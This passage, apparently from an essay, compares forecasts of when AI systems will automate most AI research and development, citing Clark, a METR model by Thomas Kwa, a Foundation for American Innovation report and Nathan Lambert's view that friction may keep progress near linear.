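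As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark sees evidence that outsiders don't, but his company gains if investors expect rapid progress. Others expect a later date or doubt that there will be a single date. In February 2026, METR published a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicts AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. The same month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI, without any single moment at which automation "happens".

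None of these three predictions is about whether the loop exceeds 1. A company could have hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and still find that each improvement takes longer than the last. Nathan Lambert expects something like this, with friction keeping progress closer to linear. The acceleration at Anthropic counts against the simplest version of his view, at least for tasks that are easy to check. He could still be right about the longer run, because rapid growth in hardware and AI labour could have hidden the friction for a time.
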